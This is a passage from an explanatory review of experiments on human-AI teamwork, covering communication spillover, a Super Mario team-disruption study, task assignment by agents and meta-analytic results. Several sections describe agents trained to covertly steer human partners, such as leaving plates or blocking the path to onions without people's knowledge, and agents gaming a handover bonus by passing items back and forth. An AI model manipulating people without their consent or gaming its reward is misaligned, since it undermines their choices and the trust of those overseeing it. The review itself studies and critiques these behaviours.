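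Once students worked out which teammate was the AI, they increasingly used it as a "secretary" (Choi and colleagues' term), asking it to repeat the list, put the items in order or say what was left. They also asked it whether an item was important, which left more of the reasoning to the AI.

People picked up little of the AI's style. They sounded slightly more confident and leader-like than students in all-human teams and used slightly more long words, both typical of the AI. But they did not adopt its constant "we", and they were no less polite, even though the AI hardly ever used a polite word. The small differences in confidence and word length are also less certain than they look, because the comparison of word categories uses more than 2,600 data points from only 216 speakers and appears to treat several messages by one person as if they came from different people.

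People with the AI also used more social words than people in all-human teams, and Choi and colleagues conclude that they took on a more social role. This seems to contradict the fall in social messages that Ju and Aral found, but the two measures count different things. The dictionary counts words about people and communication, so a request such as "please remind us what's left" could raise the count of social and polite words even though its purpose is to get work done. Ju and Aral's method would probably label the same request as task-oriented. The students may therefore have been giving the AI more orders instead of building more rapport.

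### Do people respond less to each other?

Spillover is when an AI's presence changes how people treat each other. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for spillover by comparing 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes in a text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI, a small Gemini model, talked the most and contributed the least new information.

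The students with the AI responded less to each other than students in all-human teams did, and this change appeared early in the session. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status in the team, and felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation.

The consultant Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the size of the human group makes the comparison difficult. Each student with the AI had one human teammate, whereas each student in the other teams had two. If the AI sends half of all messages and the two students a quarter each, two-thirds of the messages a student receives come from the AI. If students reply equally often to whoever wrote last, two-thirds of their replies will also go to the AI, even if they are as interested in each other as before. Nixon and colleagues used measures for each student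 to reduce this problem, but these can't correct for differences in how pairs and groups of three behave.

Arithmetic alone doesn't explain the feelings as easily, but a talkative human might have caused them too. The experiment did not vary how much the AI talked. Students who already felt left out may have said less, leaving the AI with a larger share of the conversation. The AI-assisted teams also included only three men, so the results provide little evidence about mixed-gender groups.

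Choi and colleagues used the same method, which compares the meaning of each message with those before it. In their survival task, people with an AI were no less responsive overall than people in all-human teams. This does not contradict the later result, because the survival task measure included responses to the AI. Together, the two experiments suggest that people with an AI may have been just as responsive overall but directed more of their responses to the AI.

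A better comparison would start with two people and then add either a person or an AI. *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming* used this design with 67 teams to study cohesion, identification with the team and psychological safety (the sense that one can speak up without being punished). The same design could show whether two people talk less to each other after any third member joins, or only after an AI does.

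### Words that carry over into later conversations

An AI can also affect what people talk about and which words they use with each other. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested this in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* with two randomised experiments. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made its suggestions warm and empathetic for some people, and formal and focused on company guidelines for the others. Each person then discussed the work face to face with an experimenter who did not know which version they had used.

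People who have just answered complaints will use some of the same words as the AI even if it has not influenced them. To allow for this, the researchers counted how many words in each of a person's remarks had appeared in that person's chat with the AI, then repeated the count with the chat of someone who had used the other version of the AI. "Sorry", for example, appeared in 35 of the empathetic chats and three of the formal ones.

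An average remark shared 3.00 words with the person's own chat and 2.79 with a chat in the other style (p = 0.02), a difference of about one word in every five remarks. In a statistical model that adjusted for remark length and differences between people, the increase was 16 per cent. The effect is small, and people may have repeated the words because the AI had persuaded them that its approach was right. The interviewer asked how a support team should answer complaints, so someone who had learned to apologise first had good reason to say "sorry".

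The second experiment put 69 people into 20 teams, which met over video calls and tried to work out hidden rules about treasure chests. At fixed intervals, the teams heard a recorded message from an AI "Puzzle Master", which could not hear or answer them. Half the teams got helpful messages, and the rest got useless or misleading ones. Within each group, half the teams heard a human voice and half heard a robotic one.

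When the AI's messages used a certain name for an important part of the puzzle, teams became more likely to use that name too. A team that had been saying "diamonds", for instance, might switch to "gems". The share of mentions that used the AI's term rose by about 15 percentage points when the messages were helpful and in a human voice, but did not rise when they were unhelpful and in a robotic voice. Teams also talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned, even though 77 per cent of people did not see the AI as part of the team.

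This last result is hardly surprising, since a hint is supposed to direct attention. Every team in the experiment had an AI, and none got the same hints from a person or on paper. Riedl and colleagues accept that printed instructions would probably have a similar effect. Their results show that an AI's words can spread through a team, but not that they spread more easily than anyone else's.

The evidence about team spirit is more tentative. Teams said "we" often when a human voice gave helpful hints and rarely when it gave unhelpful ones. With an unhelpful robotic voice, people's pronouns suggested a close group. Riedl and colleagues think people unite by treating a useless robot as an outsider. They think a useless voice that sounds human is harder to exclude. Each combination had only five teams, so one or two unusually talkative groups could have produced the pattern.

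### Why the amount of talk rises in one team and falls in another

Human-AI teams typically communicate less than human teams, according to *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). The advertising experiment is an exception, and it differed from the other experiments in several ways.

| Experiment | Channel | People in the team with the AI | Each person's talk, compared with all-human teams |
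|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising (Ju and Aral) | Text | One | 56% more messages |
| Survival ranking (Choi and colleagues) | Text | Two | 20% fewer messages, not significant |
| Aircraft with synthetic pilot | Text | Two | Less information volunteered and requested across the team |
| Spacecraft (Qin and colleagues) | Speech | Two | Less frequent and shorter |

Whether teams type or speak can't fully explain the difference, because some text experiments found more talk with an AI and others found less. It may still matter, because people in a chat can type at the same time as the AI, while a spoken message from the AI takes up time when others would otherwise speak. This may have happened in the spacecraft crews, where "Alice", the supposed AI, talked more than either pilot.

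The number of people fits the results better. Someone whose only partner is an AI has to send it every message, but in a larger team the AI can do some of the talking that people would have done, such as summarising the list so that neither student has to. However, the advertising experiment was also the only one of the four whose agent was told to ask before each action, so those instructions could have caused the rise instead.

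People should send more messages to an agent that needs instructions, as long as they think the messages are worth the effort. The synthetic pilot also needed information from its teammates, yet those teams communicated less. Perhaps people will write often to an agent that replies fluently and acts on what they say, but write as little as possible to one that struggles to understand them.

Time pressure might make people talk less. A person writing an ad can stop to explain what they want, while a spacecraft pilot has to steer through the next ring within seconds. But the advertising and spacecraft experiments also differed in communication channel and team size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

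None of these experiments tested any of the four explanations by changing one condition and measuring how the AI's effect on the amount people talked changed. The spacecraft experiment came closest because it varied the rules about talking. Both kinds of crew talked more when the rules were freer, but this doesn't explain why crews with Alice talked less. Riedl and colleagues varied the AI's voice and helpfulness, but they studied people's choice of words and topics rather than how much they talked.

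Researchers could test this directly on Ju and Aral's platform. They could have one or two people work with the same agent, let it either edit freely or ask before every edit, and count what people write to the agent separately from what they write to each other. If the requests for approval caused the extra messages, most of the increase should disappear when the agent can edit freely, even with only one person on the team. Agents have also improved a lot since GPT-4o, and someone who can get a finished set of ads from one request may have little reason to send 35 messages.

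## Why can a team do worse after a better player joins it?

A team does worse when it loses more from poorer coordination than it gains from the new player's skill. In the best-known experiment, an AI that was better than nearly everyone at a cooking game lowered the scores of the pairs it joined and of the pairs playing beside them. The pairs it joined had caught up by the end, after six minutes of play with the AI. Less is known about whether a new human player would have had the same effect.

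### Replacing a person in Super Mario Party

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) used Dash and Dine, a short game within Super Mario Party on the Nintendo Switch. Four players have one minute to fetch a recipe's ingredients. The researchers called each group of four a "firm" and split it into two pairs. Partners had to divide the fetching between them, and the two pairs had to keep their characters from colliding.

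People first played alone, which let the researchers measure each person's skill. Then 110 pairs played 12 one-minute rounds. After the sixth round, in some pairs, the game's built-in AI replaced one member. Everyone on a team earned a bonus if the team did well.

Bruce Kogut gave the main figures in a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review. Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round and people collected 6.4. Only 3 per cent of the people did better than the AI.

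If a pair's score were the sum of its members' solo scores, two average people would collect 12.8 ingredients a round, and an average person with the AI would collect 13.9, about 9 per cent more. In the first round after the change, pairs with the AI collected 8 per cent fewer than pairs that had kept their members. That is about 11.8 ingredients, which is 15 per cent below the expected 13.9.

| Round | Result compared with unchanged pairs | Loss compared with the expected output |
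|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% fewer ingredients | 15% |
| 8 to 11 | About 4% fewer | 12% |
| 12 | No difference | 8% |

By round 12 (the last row), the pairs with the AI had caught up with the unchanged pairs. This was not a full recovery, because they still did no better than the unchanged pairs despite having a better player.

Over the six rounds, the gap adds up to 24 per cent of one round's output, or about three ingredients. This matches the magazine's statement that pairs with the AI gathered three fewer ingredients than unchanged pairs, if that figure is the total for all six rounds.

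Solo scores are only a rough guide to what a pair should achieve, because someone playing alone doesn't have to avoid a partner or compete with one for the same tomato. Two fast players may get in each other's way more than two slow ones. If so, even a human partner as quick as the AI would have added less than 9 per cent.

The 15 per cent loss is probably an upper estimate, because people may also have improved with practice. They played alone at the start and had played six more rounds by round seven, while the AI presumably played as before. If practice had raised the average person's solo score to 7.0, replacing one person with the AI should have added only about 4 per cent, and the loss in the first round would be 11 per cent instead of 15. If people had caught up with the AI completely, the loss would be the observed 8 per cent. Some loss therefore remains unless the AI was by then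 worse than the people it replaced.

### Collisions, routines and morale

Collisions are the best-supported explanation for the drop. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found more coordination failures in teams with the AI. Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, reports that people became worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into teammates more often. In a one-minute round, a few bumps could easily keep a team from collecting an ingredient.

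The school also reports that individual people became less productive. If the AI kept collecting 7.5 ingredients a round, its partner must have collected about 4.3 in the first round, a third less than an average person alone. The AI could have caused some of this drop by getting to ingredients first, as a faster cook does in Overcooked. But that alone would not lower the pair's total, so at least one of them must have been losing time. If the collisions slowed the AI too, its partner's output fell by less than a third.

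The researchers think the AI also broke the pairs' routines. Two partners might learn that one goes left and the other right, so they don't have to talk or watch each other. A new partner doesn't know the routine, and the remaining player may be unable to explain it because the pair never put it into words.

Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, designed a test of this idea. Some people would keep the same partner for the first six rounds, while others would change partners within their group of four every round and have to rely more on talking. In an earlier version of the plan, they predicted that people with a fixed partner would talk less and score higher at first, but that their scores would fall more when the AI joined. Neither the article's abstract nor Kogut's interview gives the result of this comparison. The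 extra collisions fit with broken routines, but they would also occur if the AI were hard to predict even for people without a routine.

Low morale is the third possible cause. The researchers surveyed players after round six and again at the end, and Kogut says that the AI made teams less sociable, which reduced motivation, effort and trust. Because the researchers assigned the AI to teams at random, the experiment is good evidence that the AI lowered trust. It is weaker evidence that lower trust reduced the scores, since people may have lost trust because they saw their scores fall.

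The timing also counts against morale as the main cause. Players answered the second survey after round 12, when pairs with the AI were scoring as well as the others. If low trust and effort had caused the drop, scores should have stayed low for as long as people felt that way. This argument isn't conclusive, because players may have been thinking of the earlier rounds when they answered. By contrast, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who did less with a better AI seem to have done so because they trusted it.

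In the surveys, 84 per cent of respondents preferred to play with their human teammates. Kogut finds this striking because the AI was the better player and the whole team shared the bonus. But pairs with the AI scored lower in most rounds, so even a player who cared only about the bonus had a good reason to prefer a person. The preference may reflect a dislike of AI, the lower scores, or the greater fun of playing with someone in the same room.

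### The pair playing alongside

The AI also affected pairs it had not joined. When one pair in a group of four received the AI, the other pair's score also fell in the first round, even though its two members had not changed. Kogut says the two drops contributed equally to the group's loss.

The AI should have raised the whole group's total from 25.6 ingredients to 26.7. If both pairs collected 8 per cent fewer than usual, the total was about 23.6, or 12 per cent less than expected.

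Both pairs did worse, and collisions explain this better than competition for ingredients does. All four characters moved around the same space, so neighbours who had learned to avoid the other pair would have to learn again once one of its members moved differently. If the AI had just taken ingredients the neighbours would otherwise have fetched, its own pair should have gained what the neighbours lost.

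The 8 per cent loss comes from comparing pairs with the AI to pairs that kept their original members. If the unchanged pairs included some of the neighbours, whose own scores had fallen, the true loss was greater.

### Why skilled players coped better

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the AI harmed low- and medium-skill teams the most. Adding up solo scores would predict the opposite, because a weak pair has the most to gain when a strong player replaces one of its members.

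That potential gain can be estimated from the published figures. If people's solo scores followed a bell curve centred on 6.4 ingredients and only 3 per cent of people beat the AI's 7.5, the best third would average about 7.0 and the weakest third about 5.8. Replacing one member with the AI should then raise a strong pair's output by about 4 per cent and a weak pair's by about 15 per cent. Weak pairs' output fell instead, so they must have lost far more to coordination than strong pairs did.

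Kogut says the most skilled players' teams collected slightly more after gaining an AI teammate. Columbia Business School says only that the AI did not harm them, so the gain may have been too small to distinguish from chance. But a strong pair could expect only about that much improvement, so these pairs may have lost almost nothing to poor coordination.

They may have had better routines, as the school suggests. They may also have needed less attention for the controls, leaving more for watching the AI. Or they may have played more Nintendo games and already known how computer-controlled characters tend to move. Kogut recommends that companies pair AI only with their most skilled workers, but if familiarity with the AI is what helped, a few practice rounds might help everyone else as much.

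### How much the recovery proves

In an interview for Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua described the drop as a short-term effect of adjusting to the AI. In his view, performance falls once, while the team learns to work with the AI, and may eventually rise above its earlier level. Kogut is more concerned about the loss, arguing that even a temporary drop of 4 per cent would matter to a large company with several AI projects.

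The two views differ mainly in their predictions for after round 12, when the experiment ended. If the changed pairs went on to gain the full 1.1 extra ingredients a round predicted from the solo scores, they would make up the three they lost in about three rounds, but if they only kept level with the unchanged pairs, they would never make up the loss.

The evidence that the gap closed also comes from a single one-minute round, the final one. The gap had stayed at 4 per cent for the four rounds before it, which doesn't look like a gradual recovery, and players might try harder when they know a round is the last. Another six rounds would have shown whether the improvement lasted. Even so, the gap fell from 8 to 4 per cent after the first minute, which suggests that people quickly learned something about playing with the AI.

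### Would a new person have done the same damage?

When an AI replaces a team member, the team loses a familiar partner and gains one that isn't human. A study can separate the effects of these two changes by comparing teams that got an AI with teams that got a new person. Comparing the AI teams only with unchanged teams would measure both effects together.

The researchers planned for this. In their first design, an AI or another person replaced a member of every team, which left no unchanged teams for comparison. In October 2019 they revised the design to give a third of the teams an AI, a third a "new hire" and a third no change, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists register their experiments in advance. The abstract of the working-paper version of *Super Mario Meets AI* confirms that they introduced both AI players and new hires at random, and Dell'Acqua's doctoral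 thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), also describes the experiment as covering both.

The journal article's abstract mentions only the AI players, however, and the researchers gave no scores in their interviews for teams with a new human teammate. When Harvard Business Review asked whether any new player would have disrupted the teams, Kogut answered that the AI "uniquely extended this disruption" to the neighbouring pairs. This implies that a new human teammate did not affect the neighbours in the same way, but it doesn't show how well that person's own pair did. Dell'Acqua told Dropbox that a new human teammate inevitably causes some disruption too.

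Suppose that pairs with a new hire also collected 8 per cent fewer ingredients in their first round. Having an unfamiliar partner would then explain the whole drop in the score. But the AI would still have been harder to work with, because its extra skill should have raised the score, while an average new hire brings no extra skill. Pairs with the AI would have fallen 15 per cent short of their expected output, compared with 8 per cent for pairs with a new hire. To fall only 8 per cent short, pairs with the AI would have had to collect as many ingredients as the unchanged pairs in the first round.

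Even with the scores for new hires, small differences would be hard to detect because the 110 pairs made up only 55 groups of four, or about 18 for each of the three conditions if the researchers divided them equally. The comparison would also depend on how much the new hires had practised, since one who had never played would slow a team down even if its routines were intact.

Two other experiments suggest that disruption is only part of the explanation. In one, University of Newcastle researchers compared pairs of people with pairs of one person and an AI in a game like Pong (Medical Xpress, 2023). They matched the AI's skill to the people's, so neither kind of team had better players, but the human pairs still did better. The researchers thought this was because people were better at reading a partner and adjusting to them.

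The spacecraft crews that Qin and colleagues studied flew with "Alice" from the first session, so they had no old routine for a newcomer to disrupt. They still scored lower than the all-human crews, although the crews also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would include new teams that start with either a person or an AI, and established teams in which a person or an AI replaces a member. If the AI lowered scores only in the established teams, disrupted routines would be the likely cause.

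## What happens when the agent decides who acts, or steers people through its moves?

People often dislike having an AI teammate assign their tasks, and in one small experiment they also finished sooner when they chose their own. An agent can also steer people without giving orders, for instance by putting a plate within their reach or standing in their way. Such steering has raised scores in a few small kitchen experiments, but there is little research on whether people notice it or would agree to it. The agents in these experiments could choose who acted or had learned to influence their partners, unlike an agent that sets the plan only because it can't change its habits.

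### A maze in which the model hands out the moves

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide who moved. The model and a person each had a marker in a maze of 25 squares, and the team succeeded as soon as either marker reached the exit. Only one marker could move per turn. The model could move its own marker or give the turn to the person, with or without a recommended direction. The person could ignore the recommendation. The model had a full description of the maze, while the person saw only the area around their own marker.

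One marker started five steps from the exit and the other started five or seven steps away, so the model was closer in some games, the person was closer in others, and in the rest they were equally close. The team had ten turns. The model wasn't told who was closer, so it had to work this out from the maze. Li and colleagues also had each model solve mazes alone.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Person got the first move: model closer | Person got the first move: level | Person got the first move: person closer |
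|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

When the routes were equally long, the three capable models made the first move themselves in 119 of 120 games. When the person was closer, they gave the person the first move in 97 of 120. No model opened a game by handing over the turn without a recommendation. This was reasonable, because the person couldn't see the whole maze and an unguided choice would have wasted the model's information.

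Command R, an older and weaker model, gave people about 60 to 65 per cent of turns, regardless of who was closer. The directions it chose, for itself or the person, were right less than half the time. An agent that often involves people may therefore be making good use of them or may be unable to do the task. Li and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which from the rate of involvement unless they also know what the agent can do alone and when the person's help is valuable.

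The table doesn't show how people responded to the models. The software recorded whether people followed each recommendation, but Li and colleagues don't report the rate. For Qwen, we can work it out from the number of turns. The 40 games in which the person was closer took 5.18 turns on average, or 207 in total. In 33 of them the person moved first, and the team needed at least five turns per game. In the other seven Qwen took the first turn itself, and the team needed at least six. These minimums add up to exactly 207, so people never made a wrong move and must have followed every correct recommendation.

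This is weak evidence of how other people would respond. The four players co-wrote the study, and each played 120 games based on the same ten mazes, so they may have learned the routes.

### Working to a robot's assignments

*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) compared assigning people their moves with letting them choose, in an experiment with 14 participants. Each person sat across a table from a robot arm and worked with it to assemble two flat figures from 14 coloured pieces. In one version, a screen showed both the person and the robot which piece to place next, and the person had to comply. In the other, the person could place any available piece, while the robot chose from the rest and took spoken requests into account. Everyone did both versions, in random order.

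People took longer and spent more time idle when they had to follow assignments (p < 0.001 for both). They also felt more frustrated, and nearly all of them felt forced to place particular pieces. Only one person preferred following assignments, and that person trusted that the robot was optimising the work but didn't understand how. Choosing freely was not significantly more mentally demanding.

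The system assigned each partner a piece that was ready to place, favouring the closest one for the person. Fewer than a third of the participants identified these factors, so a short explanation might have made the assignments less annoying.

The difference in time is weaker evidence against assignment in general. In the version where the robot assigned the work, it also set the pace, and the job ended after a fixed number of robot actions. A system that assigned people several pieces in advance might have avoided much of the waiting. The freer version also let people give the robot instructions, so the experiment can't show whether they valued choosing their own work or having a say in the robot's.

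Other evidence also suggests that people prefer not to be led. Mayer and colleagues analysed the choices of 287 people, who preferred agents that gave way to them and left them a meaningful part of the task over agents that dominated it. But a preference for leading may weaken when the agent clearly knows more, as it did in the maze.

An agent that assigns work based only on accuracy may keep the interesting jobs and leave people the dull ones. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) studies this problem by asking participants to assign tasks to a person or an AI when the choice affects both accuracy and the worker's enjoyment.

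### Steering with a plate on the counter

An agent that can't speak can still change what people do. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to do this in Overcooked using only recorded games between people. In one task, a soup earned double if the person delivered it instead of the agent. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near the person and go fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped the onion they were carrying, took the plate and served the soup.

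None of the recorded games contained the whole trick, but some contained parts of it. In one game, a player might put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and in another, a player might pick up a plate that happened to be close. The training method estimates the value of each action from what followed it in the recordings, and it can combine steps from different games.

Suppose a soup earns 40 points if the person serves it and 20 if the agent does. If the agent leaves a plate beside the person, the person serves the soup half the time and the agent serves it the other half. Leaving the plate there makes the soup worth 30 points on average, compared with 20 if the agent always serves it. The agent can learn this without seeing one player pass a plate to another on purpose.

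A second kind of agent tried to change people's strategy for longer. Here, soups made only of tomatoes earned double. The agent estimated the person's goal from their recent moves. It blocked the way to the onions while the person seemed to be heading there, then moved aside once they turned towards the tomatoes. The aim was for the person to keep choosing tomatoes even after the path was clear.

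Hong and colleagues tested the agents with ten people, and the steering agents scored higher than agents that imitated the recorded players. To check whether influence was responsible, they also paired the second kind of agent and its rivals with a program that always fetched onions, whatever its partner did. All the agents scored about the same with this program, which is good evidence that the advantage came from how people responded, although the sample was small.

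The researchers also point out that teams earned much more in the last 100 time steps than in the first 100. This is less convincing because every game starts with empty pots, so teams would earn less at the beginning even if nobody changed their strategy.

### How a fast agent makes the person the leader

Who leads can also depend on how quickly each side reacts. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a leader-follower equilibrium, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses first, knowing that the follower will make the best reply.

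In the earlier two-option game, both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. A team can stay stuck on B, the worse plan, because either partner would lose by switching alone. A leader whose partner reliably follows can choose A instead.

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, the follow-up to the bar experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, people became leaders without being told how. In the main version, 30 people moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible for 25 seconds at a time. The circle's size depended on the mouse position and on two hidden numbers, which an AI adjusted towards its own goal. The instructions did not explain how the AI adapted.

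At each update, the AI closed a fixed fraction of the gap between its current numbers and its best reply. If it updated 60 times a second, as often as the experiment recorded data, a fraction of 0.001 would close about 6 per cent of the gap in one second, 0.01 would close 45 per cent, and 0.1 would close almost all of it.

As in the bar experiment, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium with a slow AI and near the leader-follower equilibrium with a fast one. With a fast AI, the circle already reflects the AI's reply, so people who look for the smallest circle find the choice that is best for a leader.

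The researchers chose a game in which both equilibria are equally good for the AI, so people did not gain at its expense. The AI did best at a middle speed only because the researchers had placed its ideal outcome halfway between the two equilibria.

A designer could therefore give people the lead by making the agent respond quickly, without explaining anything to them. People who can lead without knowing how the agent reacts to them can probably also follow without realizing it.

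### An agent rewarded for influencing its team

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, made influence part of the training reward. Their method has three stages:

- **Create a pool of teams.** Five teams of agents learn to cook together. An agent earns a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to take an important action within the next four steps. If the predicted chance rises from 20 to 50 per cent for one teammate and stays the same for the other, the bonus is the average rise, 0.15.
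- **Recognise how a team is playing.** A program looks at the last 20 time steps and estimates which of the five teams the current play resembles.
- **Steer towards the better teams.** The final agent trains with another bonus for making play more like that of the high-scoring teams. Suppose one team has a quality of 1 and another 0.4. Play that resembles them 30 and 70 per cent has a quality of 0.58. If it resembles them 60 and 40 per cent ten steps later, its quality is 0.76, and the agent earns a bonus based on the rise of 0.18.

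Rewarding every handover, a simpler method, cut the average score from 105 to 48 in simulations with three agents in one kitchen. Sheng and Paleja think some teams learned to pass items back and forth for the bonus instead of making soup.

They then tested the steering agent with 30 people. Ten played with it alone and 20 in pairs. Everyone also played with two rival agents, which had trained with varied partners but without steering. People played in three kitchens and were not allowed to talk. The game waited for every player to choose a move, so the agents couldn't win by being quicker.

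With one person, the steering agent did best in a kitchen called Pipeline, where the cooks must pass items along a chain. Teams averaged 251 points with it, versus 217 and 174 with the two rival agents. With two people, it did best in Forced Coordination, where teams averaged 479 points, versus 435 and 423 with the rival agents. It had no significant advantage in the other two kitchens for either team size.

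The clearest result is the comparison between the steering agent and the weaker rival in Pipeline. Its p-value of 0.0039 is the lowest the test can give for ten people after Sheng and Paleja's correction, so all ten must have scored higher with the steering agent. They corrected for two comparisons at a time. If they had corrected for all 12, only this result would have remained significant.

These scores do not show that the agent changed what people did, since it may just have been better at its own part of the job. Hong and colleagues included a partner that could not be influenced, but Sheng and Paleja did not. Sheng and Paleja could still check their recordings to see whether people changed jobs or routes more often after the steering agent's moves than after the rival agents' moves. People on the three-member teams trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents, despite the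 steering agent's better scores.

### From following to leading

A Carnegie Mellon University thesis, *From Following to Leading*, covers both agents that adapt to a partner and agents that try to change how the partner learns. Its study with 119 people tested only agents that adapt.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes that study and its agent, TALENTS. The agent judges which type of teammate it has by comparing what each type would do next with what the person does. It never rules out a type completely, so it can respond if the person changes strategy during a game. TALENTS therefore follows the person's strategy instead of trying to replace it.

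Each participant played four-minute rounds with TALENTS and two rival agents in one of three kitchens. Scores were reliably higher with TALENTS than with either rival (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003), but its ratings were reliably better than those of only the simpler rival. Judging from the published statistics, the score comparison included about 86 people and the ratings comparison about 64, after the researchers removed inactive players and careless answers. They also slowed the agents to a human pace, since people take only three or four actions a second in a game that allows ten.

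The last part of the thesis examines an agent that predicts how its partner will learn and uses that prediction to guide the partner towards a better convention. In the two-option game, an agent that only adapts would settle for B if its partner plays B, but one that influences learning might go a few rounds without points to get its partner to switch to A.

Sriraman and colleagues trained an agent to find out whether its partner could follow its lead. The agent did especially well when some conventions earned more than others, which is when steering a partner can help. But they tested it only with other trained agents.

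### Better plans without people's knowledge

Steering could help people who would otherwise settle on a worse plan because they lack information or fail to coordinate. Hong and colleagues compare agents that steer people to coaches who help them find better strategies. They also warn that an agent with the wrong goal or the wrong picture of the situation can lead people to do worse.

We can't tell from a higher score which of these has happened, because the score doesn't include the effort a plan takes. An agent that learns only from the score would count a better-scoring plan as a success even if the person had good reason to prefer the old one.

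Steering also gives people less chance to object than an assignment does. In the maze, people could see each recommendation and reject it. When the agent puts a plate on the counter, the person can ignore it but may not realize that the agent is trying to change their role. Blocking access to the onions is harder to justify because it removes an option.

In the tomato task, the agent steered partners who would otherwise have treated all soups as equally valuable. If the agent had been able to speak, it could have told them that tomato soup earned double and let them decide. Steering without words is easier to defend when there is no time or means to explain, and when people have agreed in advance to work with an agent that steers them this way.

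Designers can't rely on people to complain if something is wrong. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people each make an iron pickaxe three times in the video game Minecraft. Managers rated and paid them but did not assign their tasks. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI that followed set rules paid 18. Workers with this AI did not report feeling significantly less motivated or less fairly treated. Workers with a harsher AI, which paid 11 cents, were less motivated and felt less fairly treated than those with human managers.

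Dong and colleagues think people react less emotionally when a machine judges them. When human managers gave the ratings after seeing the AI's advice, workers' sense of fairness again depended strongly on whether the rating matched their own view of their skill. Another, simpler explanation for the lack of protest is that each worker had only one kind of manager, so those with the AI couldn't see that human managers paid more. The AI also rated 88 per cent of attempts as "intermediate", which is how 61 per cent of workers had rated themselves, so many had little reason to feel insulted.

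People steered by an agent face a similar problem, because they usually can't see what the team would have done without the steering. Sheng and Paleja warn that a steering agent could disrupt coordination between people or put the score ahead of what its users want. They told their own participants only the rules and goal of the game, not how the agents worked.

In a future experiment, researchers could tell half the players that the agent will try to influence them, and let those players switch this off. Afterwards, the researchers could ask all the players which changes of plan had been their own idea. If informed players left the steering on and scored as well as the others, the objection about consent would be much weaker. If the benefit disappeared for informed players, the method would have depended on keeping people unaware.

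## Which tasks and circumstances change how people respond?

People benefit more from an AI partner when they are good at the task themselves, learn how its decisions turned out, and can discard its bad work before it affects their own. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways. One exception is a large experiment with economic games, in which people cooperated less when they knew an AI was making their partner's decision.

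### Better than a person, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

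The second figure varied with the kind of task and with which partner was stronger.

| Comparisons | Combination against the better partner alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose between set options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text | +0.19 |
| People did better alone than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI did better alone than people | −0.54 |

Only 34 comparisons involved creating something, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creating and choosing was statistically significant.

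One experiment in the collection helps explain why it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake or classified pictures of birds, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. On hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone.

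The hotel result is consistent with people taking the AI's answer in 78 per cent of cases and their own in the rest, without knowing which was better. No such mixture can explain the bird result, because its accuracy would fall between 73 and 81 per cent. People must have been fairly good at telling when the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know better when to trust an AI. The Super Mario experiment fits this, since the most skilled players' performance fell the least when the AI joined.

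The AI still helped on the hotel reviews, raising people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, compared with 9 on the birds. The team falls short only when compared with an AI working alone. The comparison with people working alone is more relevant when the law or safety requires a person to decide.

In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the average is weak evidence about agents that act on their own. AI has also improved a lot since 2023 and is now the stronger partner on more tasks, which would lower the average if the pattern held. The pattern did not hold in Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, where the agents were stronger than the people but the two did best together.

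On difficult cases, even experts may be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which radiologists saw assessments from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Seeing the assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. They did better when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, but when it was uncertain, they did worse than with no AI. The spacecraft crews who thought they were flying with an AI also fell further behind on the narrower rings, although those rings always came last.

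### What people can learn from feedback

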